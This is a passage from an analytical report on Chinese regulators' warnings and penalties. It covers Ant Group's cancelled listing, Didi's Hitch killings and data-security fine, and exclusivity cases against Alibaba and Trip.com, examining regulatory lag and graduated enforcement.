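On November 2 the central bank and the banking, securities and foreign exchange regulators summoned Ma and Ant's chairman and chief executive to a joint administrative interview. That evening the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online small loans. The rules would require an internet lender to provide at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant was providing about 2%, according to the South China Morning Post. If all of Ant's consumer credit were covered, Ant would have had to provide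 about CNY520 billion, but this is an upper limit because not every loan was made jointly with a bank.

The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on November 3, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half of the sale. Ant had expected to raise at least $34.5 billion, more than any company before it. On November 5 it called off the Shanghai offering and announced refunds for investors.

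The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the interview and the changing regulatory environment and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing. It did not accuse Ant of breaking any law. An interview carries no direct penalty, but this one became grounds for stopping what would have been the largest share sale in history. Officials could stop the sale because Ant needed their permission to list, but they had no comparable power over the loans it was making every day.

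### The later interviews and the restructuring

The four regulators interviewed Ant again on December 26, 2020 and April 12, 2021. On April 29 they summoned 13 other companies with financial businesses, including Tencent, ByteDance, and the finance arms of JD.com, Didi and Trip.com. The table compares the demands. Its sources are the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* for December 26, Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) for April 12, and China Banking News for April 29.

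| Subject | Ant, December 2020 | Ant, April 12, 2021 | 13 platforms, April 29, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Return to its roots in payments; compete fairly | Cut Alipay's improper links to Huabei and Jiebei; offer more ways to pay | Cut improper links between payment tools and other financial products |
| Personal credit data | Obtain a license for credit reporting; protect privacy | End its "information monopoly"; collect only the data it needs | End information monopolies; work through licensed credit agencies |
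| Structure | Set up a financial holding company with enough capital | Bring every financial business into the holding company | Apply for holding company status if they qualify |
| Lending and insurance | Correct its lending, insurance and wealth management | Correct unlawful products; limit borrowing and the spread of risk | Hold a license for every financial activity; run online loans and insurance prudently |
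| Funds and securities | Follow the law in its fund and securities businesses | Shrink Yu'e Bao | Follow standard rules on securitization and overseas listings |

In December, regulators' demands of Ant were mostly general principles. By April the demands named particular products, and Caixin's *The Rectification and Remaking of Ant Group* (2021) suggested that the agreed plan might become a template for Ant's peers. The meeting of April 29 supported this. Liu's *Beijing summons online financial platforms and warns over unfair market practices* reported that regulators told the 13 companies to inspect themselves and correct what they found. Regulators announced no fines that day, even though they described unlicensed business and violations of consumers' rights as widespread.

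Regulators took care to keep Ant's services running, which they had not done for peer-to-peer lending platforms. In January 2021 the central bank's governor, Yi Gang, said that Alipay was working normally and suggested that Ant could still list if it followed the law, according to Caixin's *Central Bank Governor Suggests Ant Group May Be Allowed to List* (2021). A licensed consumer finance company with its own capital, half owned by Ant, took over the lending services Huabei and Jiebei. Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the voting rights fell from more than half to about 6%.

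In July 2023 regulators fined Ant CNY7.12 billion (about $985 million) for violations that included failures in consumer protection and anti-money-laundering controls. Tencent and its payments subsidiary paid CNY2.99 billion. *Ant Group's Quiet Return* (Shi, 2026) treats these fines as the end of the crackdown and estimates that Ant's value had fallen from $280 billion before the canceled listing to around $79 billion. Ant's fine was about 0.5% of that drop, part of which reflects a wider fall in Chinese technology shares.

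The order of events also looked little like graduated enforcement. Ant lost its share sale the day after a joint interview, before it had a real chance to respond, and received its formal penalty 32 months later, after most of its restructuring was done. Other companies could learn that regulators were now dangerous, but not which violation would lead to which response.

### Punishment for a speech, or a late response to a known risk?

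Many foreign reporters saw the suspension as revenge. Anne Stevenson-Yang, an investment researcher, told Fortune (2020) that it was the regulators' way of "telling Jack Ma what his place is". The timing supports her, because securities regulators had recently approved the listing and nothing about Ant's loans changed in the ten days between the speech and the suspension. The Journal's sources also said that Ma's criticism had infuriated China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that Xi made the decision himself.

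However, regulators had been worried about Ant long before Ma spoke. The central bank had been drafting rules since 2018 and finished one set in September 2020. Caixin's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020), published two days after the suspension, questioned the emphasis on the speech. A column in Fortune (2020) reported a similar view from the analyst Rui Ma, who saw the halt as part of a campaign, months in the making, against large platforms. Zhang reverses the usual story and reads the speech as Jack Ma's last attempt to fend off rules he knew were coming.

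The content of the demands is also hard to explain as revenge. At the April 29 meeting, thirteen companies whose founders had not given that speech received much the same instructions as Ant. *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* (2020), published by *Pekingnology*, a newsletter on Chinese policy, called the December list "too technical to be persecution". That is weaker evidence, since a government with a grudge can easily write technical demands.

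In its investigation, the Journal reported another motive, which fits neither account. Before the speech, the central government had begun examining who owned Ant, and officials disliked finding that the listing would make billions for people connected to political families that Xi saw as potential rivals. That would have been a reason to stop the sale, but one unrelated to whether borrowers would repay.

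The known risk best explains what regulators asked for, while the speech and the ownership inquiry help explain why they acted so abruptly. The listing date also mattered, because once the shares were trading, a 30% funding rule would have cut their price and hurt everyone who had just bought them. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) made a similar argument, calling the cancellation responsible because new rules might change how Ant made money. But that was equally true when officials approved the sale. If Ma had kept quiet, the central bank would probably still have tightened the lending rules, but perhaps only after the public had bought shares. A system that depends on such accidents can't be relied on to stop a risk in time, even if its experts have understood the risk for years.

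### Did the crackdown prevent a crisis?

Ant never had a lending crisis, which we should expect whether the crackdown worked or the loans had been sound all along.

A repeat of the peer-to-peer lending collapse was unlikely. Nearly four in ten of the loans Ant had arranged would have had to go bad to match the CNY800 billion that failed platforms still owed in 2020. A smaller failure was more plausible. If borrowers had defaulted on 5% of Ant's consumer credit and lenders had recovered nothing, its partners and the investors in its securities would have lost about CNY85 billion. Large state banks could probably have absorbed their share, but some of Ant's rural partner banks might not have, depending on how much they had lent through it.

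The best evidence would come from individual loan records. Researchers could follow the loans Ant arranged before November 2020 until borrowers repaid or defaulted, and compare them with loans the same banks approved themselves for similar customers. If Ant's loans did clearly worse, moral hazard was probably doing damage. Researchers could also check whether Ant became more selective once its own consumer finance company carried more of the risk. The economy changed over those years, so this test would need a comparison with platforms that still carried very little risk. Records of what Ant's borrowers owed elsewhere would show whether the gaps Ling described had hidden dangerous debts. The small banks' accounts would show how large a loss they could have survived.

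The crackdown came too late for some customers. Regulators said in December 2020 that Ant had harmed consumers' rights, and Zhang cites reports that it had used deceptive tactics to get young students to borrow. Halting the share sale could prevent future bank losses, but it didn't help people who already had debts they shouldn't have taken on.

The change in Ant itself seems to have lasted. According to Shi, it stopped preparing an application for a Hong Kong stablecoin license in October 2025, within days of a directive from Beijing. (A stablecoin is a digital token that keeps a fixed value against a currency.) Ant's lending business is growing again, now with regulators' approval. Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market With $275 Million Debut Issue* (2025) reports that the central bank let its consumer finance company issue up to CNY15 billion in bonds in 2025.

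The rest of the industry changed less. Regulators were still closing loopholes in online lending more than four years after the April 2021 meeting, and in October 2025 they capped the total cost to borrowers at 24% a year. Caixin's *China's Online Lending Crackdown Accelerates Industry Shakeout* (2026) describes smaller platforms leaving the market and one lender, Shuhe, losing CNY684 million in a quarter, while Ant held up well. Ant's stronger capital may be one reason, but a company with a billion payment customers might have done well under the new rules anyway.

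## Didi, passenger safety and data security

Regulators acted against Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, two days after its June 2021 listing in New York, whereas they had stopped Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Officials had reportedly advised Didi to delay the listing, and a year later the CAC fined it about CNY8 billion. Didi had already received warnings over passenger safety. In 2018, two women died within four months while using its carpooling service, and transport officials responded with interviews, inspections and orders to correct problems.

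### The warnings before the first killing

Didi launched its carpooling service, Hitch, in June 2015. Car owners used it to pick up passengers going the same way, for less than a normal fare. When Didi cut its subsidies, trips fell, and the service's manager noticed that women were 10% more likely than men to get a ride from the mostly male drivers. According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2018), she then let users see each other's sex and photograph and tag each other with descriptions, which often focused on women's looks. An analyst told Caixin that this had drawn potential predators to the platform.

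Didi was also lax about who could drive. In Beijing its regular drivers had to be registered residents of the city, but a manager who rented cars to them estimated that only one in ten was. Online agents charged CNY600 to CNY1,500 to wipe a driver's demerit points. Stricter checks would have left Didi with fewer drivers and fewer rides to sell, so it had a commercial reason to avoid them.

Officials knew about some of this. In 2016 Shenzhen's government found more than 3,000 drivers in the city with histories of drug use or serious crime and told Didi and its competitors to improve their background checks. Fortune (2016) reported that a Didi driver committed a murder about a month later. Xinmin Evening News (2018) reported that a Beijing court had disclosed earlier in 2018 that Didi's platform had led to far more criminal cases than the public knew about.

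On May 5, 2018, a Hitch driver in Zhengzhou allegedly killed a 21-year-old flight attendant. Another passenger had already accused him of verbal harassment. Didi's staff tried to contact him five times and then dropped the case, according to The China Project's *Public outrage at Didi boils over with second passenger killing*.

Didi suspended Hitch for a week (Jiang 2018, *Didi to suspend 'hitch' service after passenger killed*). The transport ministry criticized some platforms in a statement for neglecting their social responsibilities (Liao 2018, *China's Transport Ministry Launches Scathing Attack on Ride-Hailing Platforms*). In June seven agencies announced that they would jointly supervise ride-hailing (Xu 2018, *Chinese Authorities Unite to Tighten Ride-Hailing Regulation After Didi Murder*). Their notice listed unlicensed operation, drivers or cars that did not match the app's records,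 data leaks, tax, unfair competition and payments, but not the handling of passengers' complaints. The notice also dealt with ride-hailing taxis, while Hitch was nominally a way for commuters to share costs, so it may not have covered the service the victim had used.

### What changed before the second killing

Didi made several changes to Hitch after May, but they did not stop a 27-year-old driver near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, from raping and killing another passenger on August 24. The table compares the changes with what happened that day. Sixth Tone's *Didi Hitch Releases First Safety Report After 2018 Passenger Deaths* and Caixin Global describe the changes, while Caixin Global and Quartz's *Another woman was murdered while using Didi’s car-pooling service* describe the killing.

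| Change after May 2018 | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition of the driver before every trip | The driver passed. He had registered with his real identity documents and had no criminal record. |
| Rewards for reporting mismatched license plates | He was using forged plates. |
| No rides with a driver of the opposite sex after 10 p.m. | The passenger got into the car at 1 p.m. |
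| Removal of photos and tags | Several drivers told Caixin that Didi had quietly brought both back shortly before the killing. |
| Better emergency assistance | A friend of the victim contacted customer service seven times, and staff repeatedly replied that they had "no authority" to act. Police waited nearly two hours for information about the driver. |

Most of these measures checked the driver's identity or limited whom he could meet and when. The best warning about this driver was his behavior, which another woman had reported to Didi a day earlier. She said he insisted she sit next to him, drove her along a remote route and followed her after she got out. Customer service promised to follow up within two hours but did not.

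A contractor explained to Caixin how staff could overlook such a complaint. Frontline staff were supposed to enter keywords into a database, and words such as "rape" or "robbery" would send the case straight to security experts. A report of a strange route and a man who followed a passenger might contain no such keyword. Staff received so much information, much of it wrong, that a problem mentioned in only one complaint attracted little attention.

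The response to the first death therefore changed the app but did not fix Didi's most important weakness, its handling of complaints. In both cases, Didi had failed to act on a complaint about the driver. After the second killing, it admitted this and called its process for sharing information with the police "cumbersome and rigid", Firstpost reported. Officials had not asked Didi to fix complaint handling, and public criticism and a general promise of joint supervision gave it little reason to do so.

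### Inspections and fifteen months without Hitch

On August 26, 2018, the transport and public security ministries, together with local authorities, summoned Didi's executives to an administrative interview and ordered an immediate overhaul of Hitch, according to China Daily. Didi suspended the service indefinitely and dismissed two executives responsible for Hitch and customer service.

In September a team from ten ministries began inspecting Didi (Li, 2018, *Safety overhaul begins for Didi*) and found 33 problems in seven areas. In November officials announced fines for Didi's executives and legal representatives but did not disclose the amounts (Zhang, 2018, *Chinese Authorities Fine Didi Executives, Keep Car-Pooling Service Off the Roads*). They also ordered Didi to keep Hitch offline until it had resolved every issue.

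The transport ministry called Didi's management of drivers and vehicles "out of control" and its emergency systems weak, according to Caixin Global's *China Regulator Slams Didi Over Safety as Startup Pledges Fixes* (2018). The ministry had already criticized the company's emergency management in September (Tang, 2018). Unauthorized drivers and vehicles were still on the platform, even though Didi's founder, Cheng Wei, said the company had introduced or improved more than ten safety measures in three months. These included audio and video recording, a button to call the police and emergency contacts, according to Wang's *Didi's hitch service remains suspended; more changes sought* (2018).

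Losing Hitch hurt Didi much more than an interview or, probably, the fines. The service had been more profitable than many of Didi's others, and it stayed offline for about fifteen months. Didi as a whole could afford the loss. Fortune (2021) reported that the company's revenue grew 11% in 2019 and that Didi called the Hitch scandal its "biggest challenge" in its prospectus.

The inspections were largely complete by October 2019. Didi said it had set aside more than CNY2 billion for safety that year, offered text-message alarms in 228 cities and recorded audio on every trip, the news site Huanqiu reported. Some unqualified drivers evidently remained after a year of inspections, because a transport official was still promising to make platforms remove them all. Hitch returned that November. Didi had planned shorter service hours for women, which would have put much of the burden of safety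 on the passengers, but dropped the idea after two days of criticism.

It is harder to tell whether passengers became safer. In its first safety report on Hitch, Didi said that 317,792 would-be drivers had failed its stricter vetting and that it had barred more than 820 people for using fraudulent photos to get past facial recognition. Passengers made less use of the new features. Only 7% shared their location with a friend, and 643 noticed a mismatched license plate and ignored it.

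These figures show that Didi was screening more drivers, but not how many attacks the screening prevented. At least three of 50 drivers who had attacked female passengers had registered despite criminal records, according to The China Project. Checking records would have stopped those three, but not the driver who killed a passenger in August 2018. Better evidence would be the number of assaults per million Hitch trips before the suspension and after the relaunch, along with how quickly staff acted on reports of threatening behavior. Without those numbers, the case that safety improved rests on the precautions themselves. For example, recording every trip probably deters some drivers and gives the police evidence against others.

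### The New York listing

The second set of warnings was private. Bloomberg's *China asked Didi to delay IPO on data concern three months ago* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that regulators including the CAC asked Didi as early as April 2021 to delay its listing because of national security concerns about its data. They worried that the disclosures required in the United States could put the data in foreign hands. Fortune (2021) cites reports that CAC officials also raised concerns about the security of Didi's network and the sensitive locations on its maps, and wanted a thorough internal review before the listing.

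The CAC had no legal authority over foreign listings, so this was advice. Didi's investors were pressing for a big payout, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Euronews (2021). The company went ahead with the listing, began trading on June 30 and raised $4.4 billion.

On July 2 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and on July 9 it ordered them to remove 25 more. People who already had the app could keep using it. Didi announced in December that it would leave the New York exchange, and it left in June 2022. New registrations resumed in January 2023, and the apps returned to the stores.

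Didi has never publicly confirmed that it ignored an instruction. It said in July 2021 that it had not known the suspension and app removal were coming, but did not answer Bloomberg's question about whether regulators had suggested delaying its IPO. American investors then sued, alleging that officials had told Didi in person to postpone it. In March 2024 a federal judge found the claim plausible enough to proceed, partly because the sanctions had come so quickly, according to Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Permits Putative Class Action*. The following January the court ordered Didi to provide testimony about its contacts with regulators, according to Law360's *Hechler v. Didi Global Inc. et al*. Didi settled for $740 million, so no trial tested whether the advice was an order. The judge approved the settlement in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO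 Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval*.

### The violations behind the fine

On July 21, 2022, the CAC fined Didi CNY8.026 billion ($1.2 billion) and fined Cheng and the company's president, Jean Liu, CNY1 million each. The agency listed 16 violations in eight groups. *Translation* (Webster, 2022) gives the list in English. The table shows the violations for which the CAC counted records.

| Information | What Didi did | Records |
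|---|---|---|
| Screenshots in users' photo albums | Collected them illegally | 12 million |
| Clipboard contents and lists of apps | Collected too much | 8.3 billion |
| Passengers' faces | Collected too much | 107 million |
| Passengers' age groups, jobs and family ties | Collected too much | 71 million |
| Passengers' home and work addresses | Collected too much | 153 million |
| Precise locations, including while the app ran in the background | Collected too much | 167 million |
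| Drivers' education | Collected too much | 143,000 |
| Drivers' national ID numbers | Stored them in plain text | 58 million |
| Passengers' travel intentions, home cities and trips away | Analyzed them without clear notice | 55.8 billion |

The last row accounts for 86% of the CAC's total of 64.7 billion records. The faces, addresses and ID numbers are a tiny share of the total but could do people much more harm than the records in that row if they leaked, so the total is a limited guide to the potential harm. In the remaining violations, Didi gave vague explanations of why it wanted data and repeatedly asked Hitch passengers for irrelevant phone permissions.

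According to the CAC, the violations began in June 2015 and lasted seven years. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, so regulators could have acted under it for at least four years before they opened the review. The 2018 inspection team, which included the Communist Party's cyberspace office (the CAC under another name), reported that Didi was storing user information in plain text. Four years later the CAC penalized Didi for storing drivers' ID numbers that way. The two findings may concern different files, but officials clearly knew that Didi handled personal data carelessly.

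The CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance", evading supervision and failing to make thorough corrections when ordered to. It did not date those orders and kept its national security findings secret, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings Didi received about data or what the most serious danger was. By the CAC's account, the violations were still going on when it announced the fine, even though Didi had gone a year without new users.

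### Why the data case brought the larger penalty

After two deaths, Didi faced an interview, a long inspection, undisclosed fines and the suspension of one service. The penalties were heavier after its unwelcome listing, when it could not sign up new customers for any of its services in China and was fined more than $1 billion. This suggests that Chinese regulators will tolerate a danger to the public for longer than a challenge to their authority. The transport ministry's behavior in 2021 fits this. It spoke mildly after a meeting with ride-hailing companies that March and became tougher only once the cybersecurity investigation was under way, according to South China Morning Post's *China's transport ministry puts more pressure on Didi*.

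Another explanation is that the CAC had stronger powers by then. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows fines of up to 5% of annual revenue. Didi's fine was above 4%, close to the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC could apply that law because the violations had continued after it took effect. The rules under which it had opened the review were much weaker. They were written mainly for critical infrastructure operators buying network equipment, and the penalties included fines of up to ten times the purchase price and up to CNY100,000 for the staff responsible, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021).

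New powers explain the size of the fine well, but they don't explain why regulators acted. The CAC ordered the apps' removal under the Cybersecurity Law, which was already in force when both women died. Revenue-based fines did not yet exist when the review began. In 2018 officials left the app in the stores even though they had evidence of poor data security and a law that let them remove it.

Didi's reported refusal to delay its listing can't fully explain its treatment either. Immediately after opening the Didi review, the CAC opened similar ones into the trucking platform Full Truck Alliance and the recruitment firm Kanzhun. Both had also just listed in the United States, but Bloomberg did not report that either had ignored advice to wait. This suggests that a foreign listing by a company with a lot of sensitive data was enough to prompt a review, and that Didi's reported refusal made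 its treatment harsher. The wider crackdown on technology companies at the time probably did too.

Officials could also more easily blame Didi directly for its data collection than for the killings, because the company itself decided what data to collect. Individual drivers committed the killings, and Didi's fault was ignoring warnings and letting unsuitable people drive. That difference may justify a different kind of penalty, but it doesn't justify waiting for a second death before requiring Didi to answer complaints.

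The CAC did try to close the gap that had let Didi list. On July 10, 2021, it proposed requiring any company with data on more than one million users to apply for a cybersecurity review before listing abroad, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Ride-Hailer Didi Agrees to Pay USD740 Million*. The rule took effect the following February. Before its own listing, Didi had received only a private warning that it could ignore.

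## Alibaba and Trip.com, the same offense five years apart

Trip.com runs Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Unlike Didi before its listing, the company received its warnings in public. In 2025 two local regulators told it to stop restricting where hotels could sell rooms and at what price. SAMR had fined Alibaba CNY18.2 billion in 2021 for forcing merchants into exclusive deals, but Trip.com kept its own exclusive deals until SAMR punished it in July 2026.

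Between the two cases, SAMR published its "Three Letters and One Notice" system, a series of steps from reminder to penalty. Comparing the cases is therefore a rough test of whether clearer steps make companies heed warnings.

### How "choose one of two" works

Chinese merchants call the practice "choose one of two" (*er xuan yi*). A dominant platform makes sellers deal only with it. If they also use a rival, the platform lowers them in its search results, withdraws their promotions or even removes their listing.

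Suppose a hotel gets 60 bookings a week through the largest platform and 25 through a smaller one. The large platform threatens to halve the hotel's bookings by showing it to fewer travelers unless it leaves the smaller one. If the hotel refuses, it loses 30 bookings. If it leaves the smaller platform, it loses 25 at most, because some of those guests would follow it. So the hotel leaves, although it would do best by staying on both. The smaller platform is now less useful to travelers, which makes the next hotel more likely to leave as well. If the smaller platform made the same threat, the hotel could ignore it, because only about a dozen bookings would be at risk.

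Size matters so much in these cases because the Anti-Monopoly Law treats exclusive dealing as an abuse when a dominant company imposes it without a good reason.

### Alibaba's years of complaints

In November 2015, JD.com reported its rival Alibaba to the agency that then policed market conduct, accusing it of making merchants stay out of other platforms' sales events. A rule that had taken effect a month earlier already barred platforms from doing this. In 2019, the microwave oven maker Galanz said its products had become hard to find on Alibaba's marketplace Tmall after it started working with another rival, Pinduoduo. Galanz sued. Merchants that need a platform have good reason to settle, and Galanz dropped the case the next year when it agreed to work with Alibaba again.

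In November 2019 SAMR called Alibaba, JD.com, Pinduoduo and other platforms to a meeting in Hangzhou and told them that forcing merchants to choose between platforms was illegal. Alibaba kept doing it.

Alibaba's penalties before the big fine were tiny. In December 2020 SAMR fined an Alibaba company CNY500,000, then the maximum, for failing to report that it had bought into a department-store chain. It fined Tmall the same amount for irregular pricing. In 2019 Alibaba had taken in CNY500,000 in China about every 35 seconds. The Anti-Monopoly Law also allowed SAMR to fine companies 1% to 10% of a year's sales for abuse of dominance, but it had not used that power against Alibaba.

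SAMR opened a case under that law on December 24, 2020, seven weeks after the halt to Ant Group's share sale. It issued its decision on April 10, 2021, finding that Alibaba had imposed exclusivity on merchants since 2015. It set the fine at 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China:

CNY455.7 billion × 4% = CNY18.2 billion

Spread over the six years from 2015 to 2020, the fine comes to about CNY3 billion a year, or 0.7% of those 2019 sales. Exclusivity may well have been worth more than that to Alibaba. JD.com, which had complained in 2015, did not recover CNY1 billion from Alibaba until December 2023, according to Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026).

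### A one-month deadline for 34 platforms

Three days after the decision, SAMR, the tax authority and the Communist Party's cyberspace office called in 34 platform companies. The companies had one month to find their own problems and then had to correct them, according to Shine's *Chinese regulators urge platform enterprises to rectify problems*. Officials said they would punish any company found breaking the law after the deadlines. They also assured the companies that the government still supported the platform economy.

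This was a cure period for much of an industry, like the one for peer-to-peer lenders in 2016. SAMR did punish another platform that year, fining Meituan, a food-delivery company, CNY3.44 billion, or 3% of its domestic sales, in October 2021 for similar exclusivity demands. But Trip.com's abuses, which SAMR later dated to 2020, continued for five years after the April meeting. The Alibaba decision had established that a dominant platform could not demand exclusivity. SAMR could have checked the leading platform in each large market once the deadlines passed, but if it checked Trip.com, it took no public action.

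### Trip.com's hotel tiers and pricing tools

Trip.com had more than half of China's online hotel-booking market from 2020 to 2025. It sorted hotels into tiers with different obligations. The table draws on Slaughter and May's account and on Beijing News' (2026) report on the penalty.

| Tier | What Trip.com demanded | How it enforced this |
|---|---|---|
| Special | No rooms on competing platforms | Gave obedient hotels the most exposure; warned others, cut their traffic or removed their label |
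| Gold | A price at least CNY20 or 5% below the price on other platforms | Lowered prices itself; cut traffic and took money from deposits if hotels resisted |
| No label | A price no higher than on other platforms | Used the same tools and penalties |

The contracts for special-tier hotels did not mention exclusivity. According to Beijing News, account managers told hotels in person that they would lose the label if they appeared on other platforms. More than 90% of special-tier hotels complied. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) said the case had moved scrutiny beyond explicit exclusivity agreements to algorithms and traffic allocation that can have similar effects. Trip.com's abuses began before Alibaba's fine, so although the fine may have encouraged platforms to keep such demands out of writing, Trip.com may already have been doing so.

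The price rule also protected Trip.com from rivals that charged lower commissions. Suppose Trip.com charges a hotel 15% and a rival charges 10%. On a CNY400 room sold through Trip.com, the hotel keeps CNY340. If it sold the room through the rival for CNY380, it would keep CNY342, and both the hotel and the guest would be better off. But a gold-tier hotel would then have to cut its Trip.com price to about CNY360, and would keep only CNY306 on each room it sold there. So the hotel doesn't offer the lower price, and the rival gains nothing by charging less commission.

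Software did much of the enforcement. A "price-adjustment assistant" monitored prices on other platforms and lowered a hotel's price if it found a lower one. Hotel managers told Beijing News that it did this without asking them and never raised a price. One said the price of a holiday room had fallen from CNY480 to CNY130. At another hotel, the price changed seven or eight times in a day, and whenever staff changed it back, the software lowered it again.

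Trip.com argued that its rules helped consumers and stopped hotels from using its marketing to attract guests and then undercutting it elsewhere. That second concern may justify some limit on undercutting, but it hardly justifies a tool that cuts a hotel's price without its consent. SAMR rejected the argument and held that short-term prices were not the only measure of consumers' interests. Bloomberg's *Hotels allege predatory pricing, forced exclusivity in Trip.com antitrust probe* (2026) reports that hotels were receiving record numbers of travelers while room rates fell, and that many operators blamed Trip.com. An oversupply of rooms could also have pushed rates down, so the complaints don't show how much of the fall Trip.com caused.

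### Two local warnings and a denial

On August 5, 2025, the market regulator of the southwestern province of Guizhou summoned Ctrip, Tongcheng, Douyin, Meituan and Fliggy. The problems it listed included forced exclusive dealing and technical interference with prices, according to MLex's *China's Guizhou regulators summon leading tourism platforms over pricing practices* (2025). It told all five platforms to inspect themselves and correct what they found.

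The market regulator in the central Chinese city of Zhengzhou then interviewed Ctrip separately. It found that the company had used contracts, platform rules and technical tools to unreasonably restrict merchants, in violation of the E-Commerce Law. It issued a rectification order on September 4. Within a month, two local regulators had identified the practices that SAMR would punish the following July.

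Trip.com denied acting monopolistically. Ng, citing an association of guesthouse owners in Yunnan province, reports that the company attributed the disputes to "cognitive discrepancies", meaning that owners had misunderstood its rules. Trip.com never publicly explained why it had not made corrections.

Trip.com announced 19 corrective measures on July 25, the day SAMR announced its penalty, and the list shows how late the changes came (National Business Daily, 2026). The company had withdrawn the price-adjustment assistant, by then renamed the "AI business assistant", in March 2026, six months after the Zhengzhou order. It ended the special and gold tiers and a second price-cutting tool only on the day of the penalty announcement. National rules in force since April had already banned platforms of any size from forcing merchants to offer the lowest price online.

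Local regulators had little power to punish Trip.com. Under SAMR's 2023 rules on abuse of dominance, SAMR handles conduct that crosses provincial borders, though it can assign a case to a province. Provincial regulators must promptly report any such case they find to SAMR. The rules authorize provincial regulators to enforce antitrust law, but not city regulators like Zhengzhou's. That may be why Zhengzhou used the E-Commerce Law, which caps fines at CNY2 million ($296,000) even for serious violations. Trip.com's sales in China were CNY47 billion in 2025.

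### SAMR's investigation and penalty

SAMR announced its antitrust case against Trip.com on January 14, 2026 (Li, 2026, *SAMR launches probe into Trip.com over suspected market dominance abuse*). The news cut Trip.com's market value by more than HK$60 billion ($7.65 billion), according to ChinaTravelNews. That was about ten times the eventual penalty, so investors evidently feared either a much harsher punishment or the loss of a profitable business practice.

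Investigators inspected Trip.com's offices, questioned hotels and competing platforms, and examined the algorithms' code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of data. Meanwhile, on June 11, SAMR, the CAC and the railway regulator summoned Trip.com and six other platforms over train ticket sales. Officials accused the platforms of selling fake services to speed up bookings, steering passengers to unsuitable routes and improperly collecting personal data, according to Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026). Trip.com had done little in response to two interviews the year before, but officials again began with an interview for this different offense. Trip.com did pay a CNY10 million fine in 2026 for illegally sending personal information abroad, ChinaTravelNews reports.

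SAMR announced the antitrust penalty on July 25. It had two parts, according to the regulator's statement, which Yicai (2026) reprinted:

Fine: CNY46.958 billion (2025 sales in China) × 7.5% = CNY3.521 billion

Confiscated gains: CNY1.658 billion

The total penalty was CNY5.179 billion, or about $765 million as converted in *Trip.com struck with $765 million penalty from China over monopoly allegations* (Associated Press, 2026). Trip.com also had to return CNY122.8 million it had taken from hotels' deposits.

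The confiscated money was commission on bookings for which Trip.com had lowered the hotel's price. SAMR had never before confiscated gains in an abuse case against a platform. It confiscated nothing for exclusivity because it couldn't tell which extra bookings exclusivity had produced. The CNY3.5 billion fine was therefore the main deterrent to exclusivity. Spread over 2020 to 2025, the fine comes to about CNY590 million a year, or 1.25% of Trip.com's 2025 domestic sales. That is nearly twice the equivalent figure for Alibaba, but a company might still accept it in return for keeping its best hotels away from competitors.

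SAMR said it based the penalty on factors including the nature, extent and duration of the conduct. Its statement did not mention the warnings from Guizhou and Zhengzhou. This falls short of graduated enforcement because other platforms could learn from the statement that the abuse drew a large penalty, but not that ignoring the warnings had affected it.

### How long each case took

The table shows regulatory lag, the time between the start of a harmful practice and effective action against it. SAMR gave only the year each company's conduct began, so the total is a range.

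| | Alibaba | Trip.com |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct, according to SAMR | 2015 | 2020 |
| First known official warning | November 2019 (meeting in Hangzhou) | August 2025 (Guizhou interview) |
| Investigation | December 2020 | January 2026 |
| Penalty | April 2021 | July 2026 |
| First warning to investigation | 13 months | 5 months |
| First warning to penalty | 17 months | just under 12 months |
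| Start of the conduct to penalty | 5¼ to 6¼ years | 5½ to 6½ years |

Regulators moved faster after warning Trip.com than after warning Alibaba, but the total delay was no shorter because Trip.com's abuses went on for about five years before the first known warning. The enforcement ladder had existed for 20 months by then, but it had no effect on Trip.com because regulators had not yet applied it to the company.

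The date of each company's first warning is uncertain. SAMR may have sent Trip.com a confidential reminder, which would make its lag from first warning longer. The Alibaba decision and the April 2021 deadline were also general warnings to every dominant platform, and if we count from then, Trip.com had more than five years' notice. Alibaba's lag is almost five and a half years if we count from JD.com's complaint instead of SAMR's meeting.

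Trip.com's conduct was also known before 2025. Shi Jianzhong, a senior adviser to the State Council's competition commission, told CCTV News (2026) that officials had mostly dealt with exclusive tiers and lowest-price rules under the E-Commerce Law or as individual contract disputes. Officials can easily miss a national pattern when they handle disputes individually. Hotels had little incentive to expose it. One manager in Anhui province told Beijing News that the hotel relied on Trip.com for business travelers and had no room to bargain. The hotel gave up its special-tier label in October 2025, a month after the Zhengzhou order, because the commission was too high.

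### Did the interviews only buy time?

Ng argues that they did, and the dates fit that argument well. Trip.com made no substantive corrections after either local warning, gave up one pricing tool two months into SAMR's investigation, and kept its exclusive tier until the penalty. Since SAMR had never confiscated a platform's gains, the company could reasonably expect to keep whatever it earned in the meantime.

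Trip.com may have believed its own denial about prices, because SAMR had not previously treated a lowest-price rule as an abuse of dominance. It is much less likely to have believed its denial about exclusivity, because SAMR had already punished two large platforms for demanding it. A company confident that its demands were legal would also have had less reason to keep them out of its contracts.

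On a more favorable reading, the system worked. Local regulators spotted the problem, Trip.com failed to correct it, and SAMR opened an investigation within about five months and imposed a heavy penalty within a year. Ng concedes that in some ways the system was supposed to work this way. Shi sees the six months between opening the case and punishing the company as a sign that antitrust enforcement has become routine. In a *People's Daily* commentary, Lin (2026) describes guidance, everyday supervision and punishment as one continuous chain.

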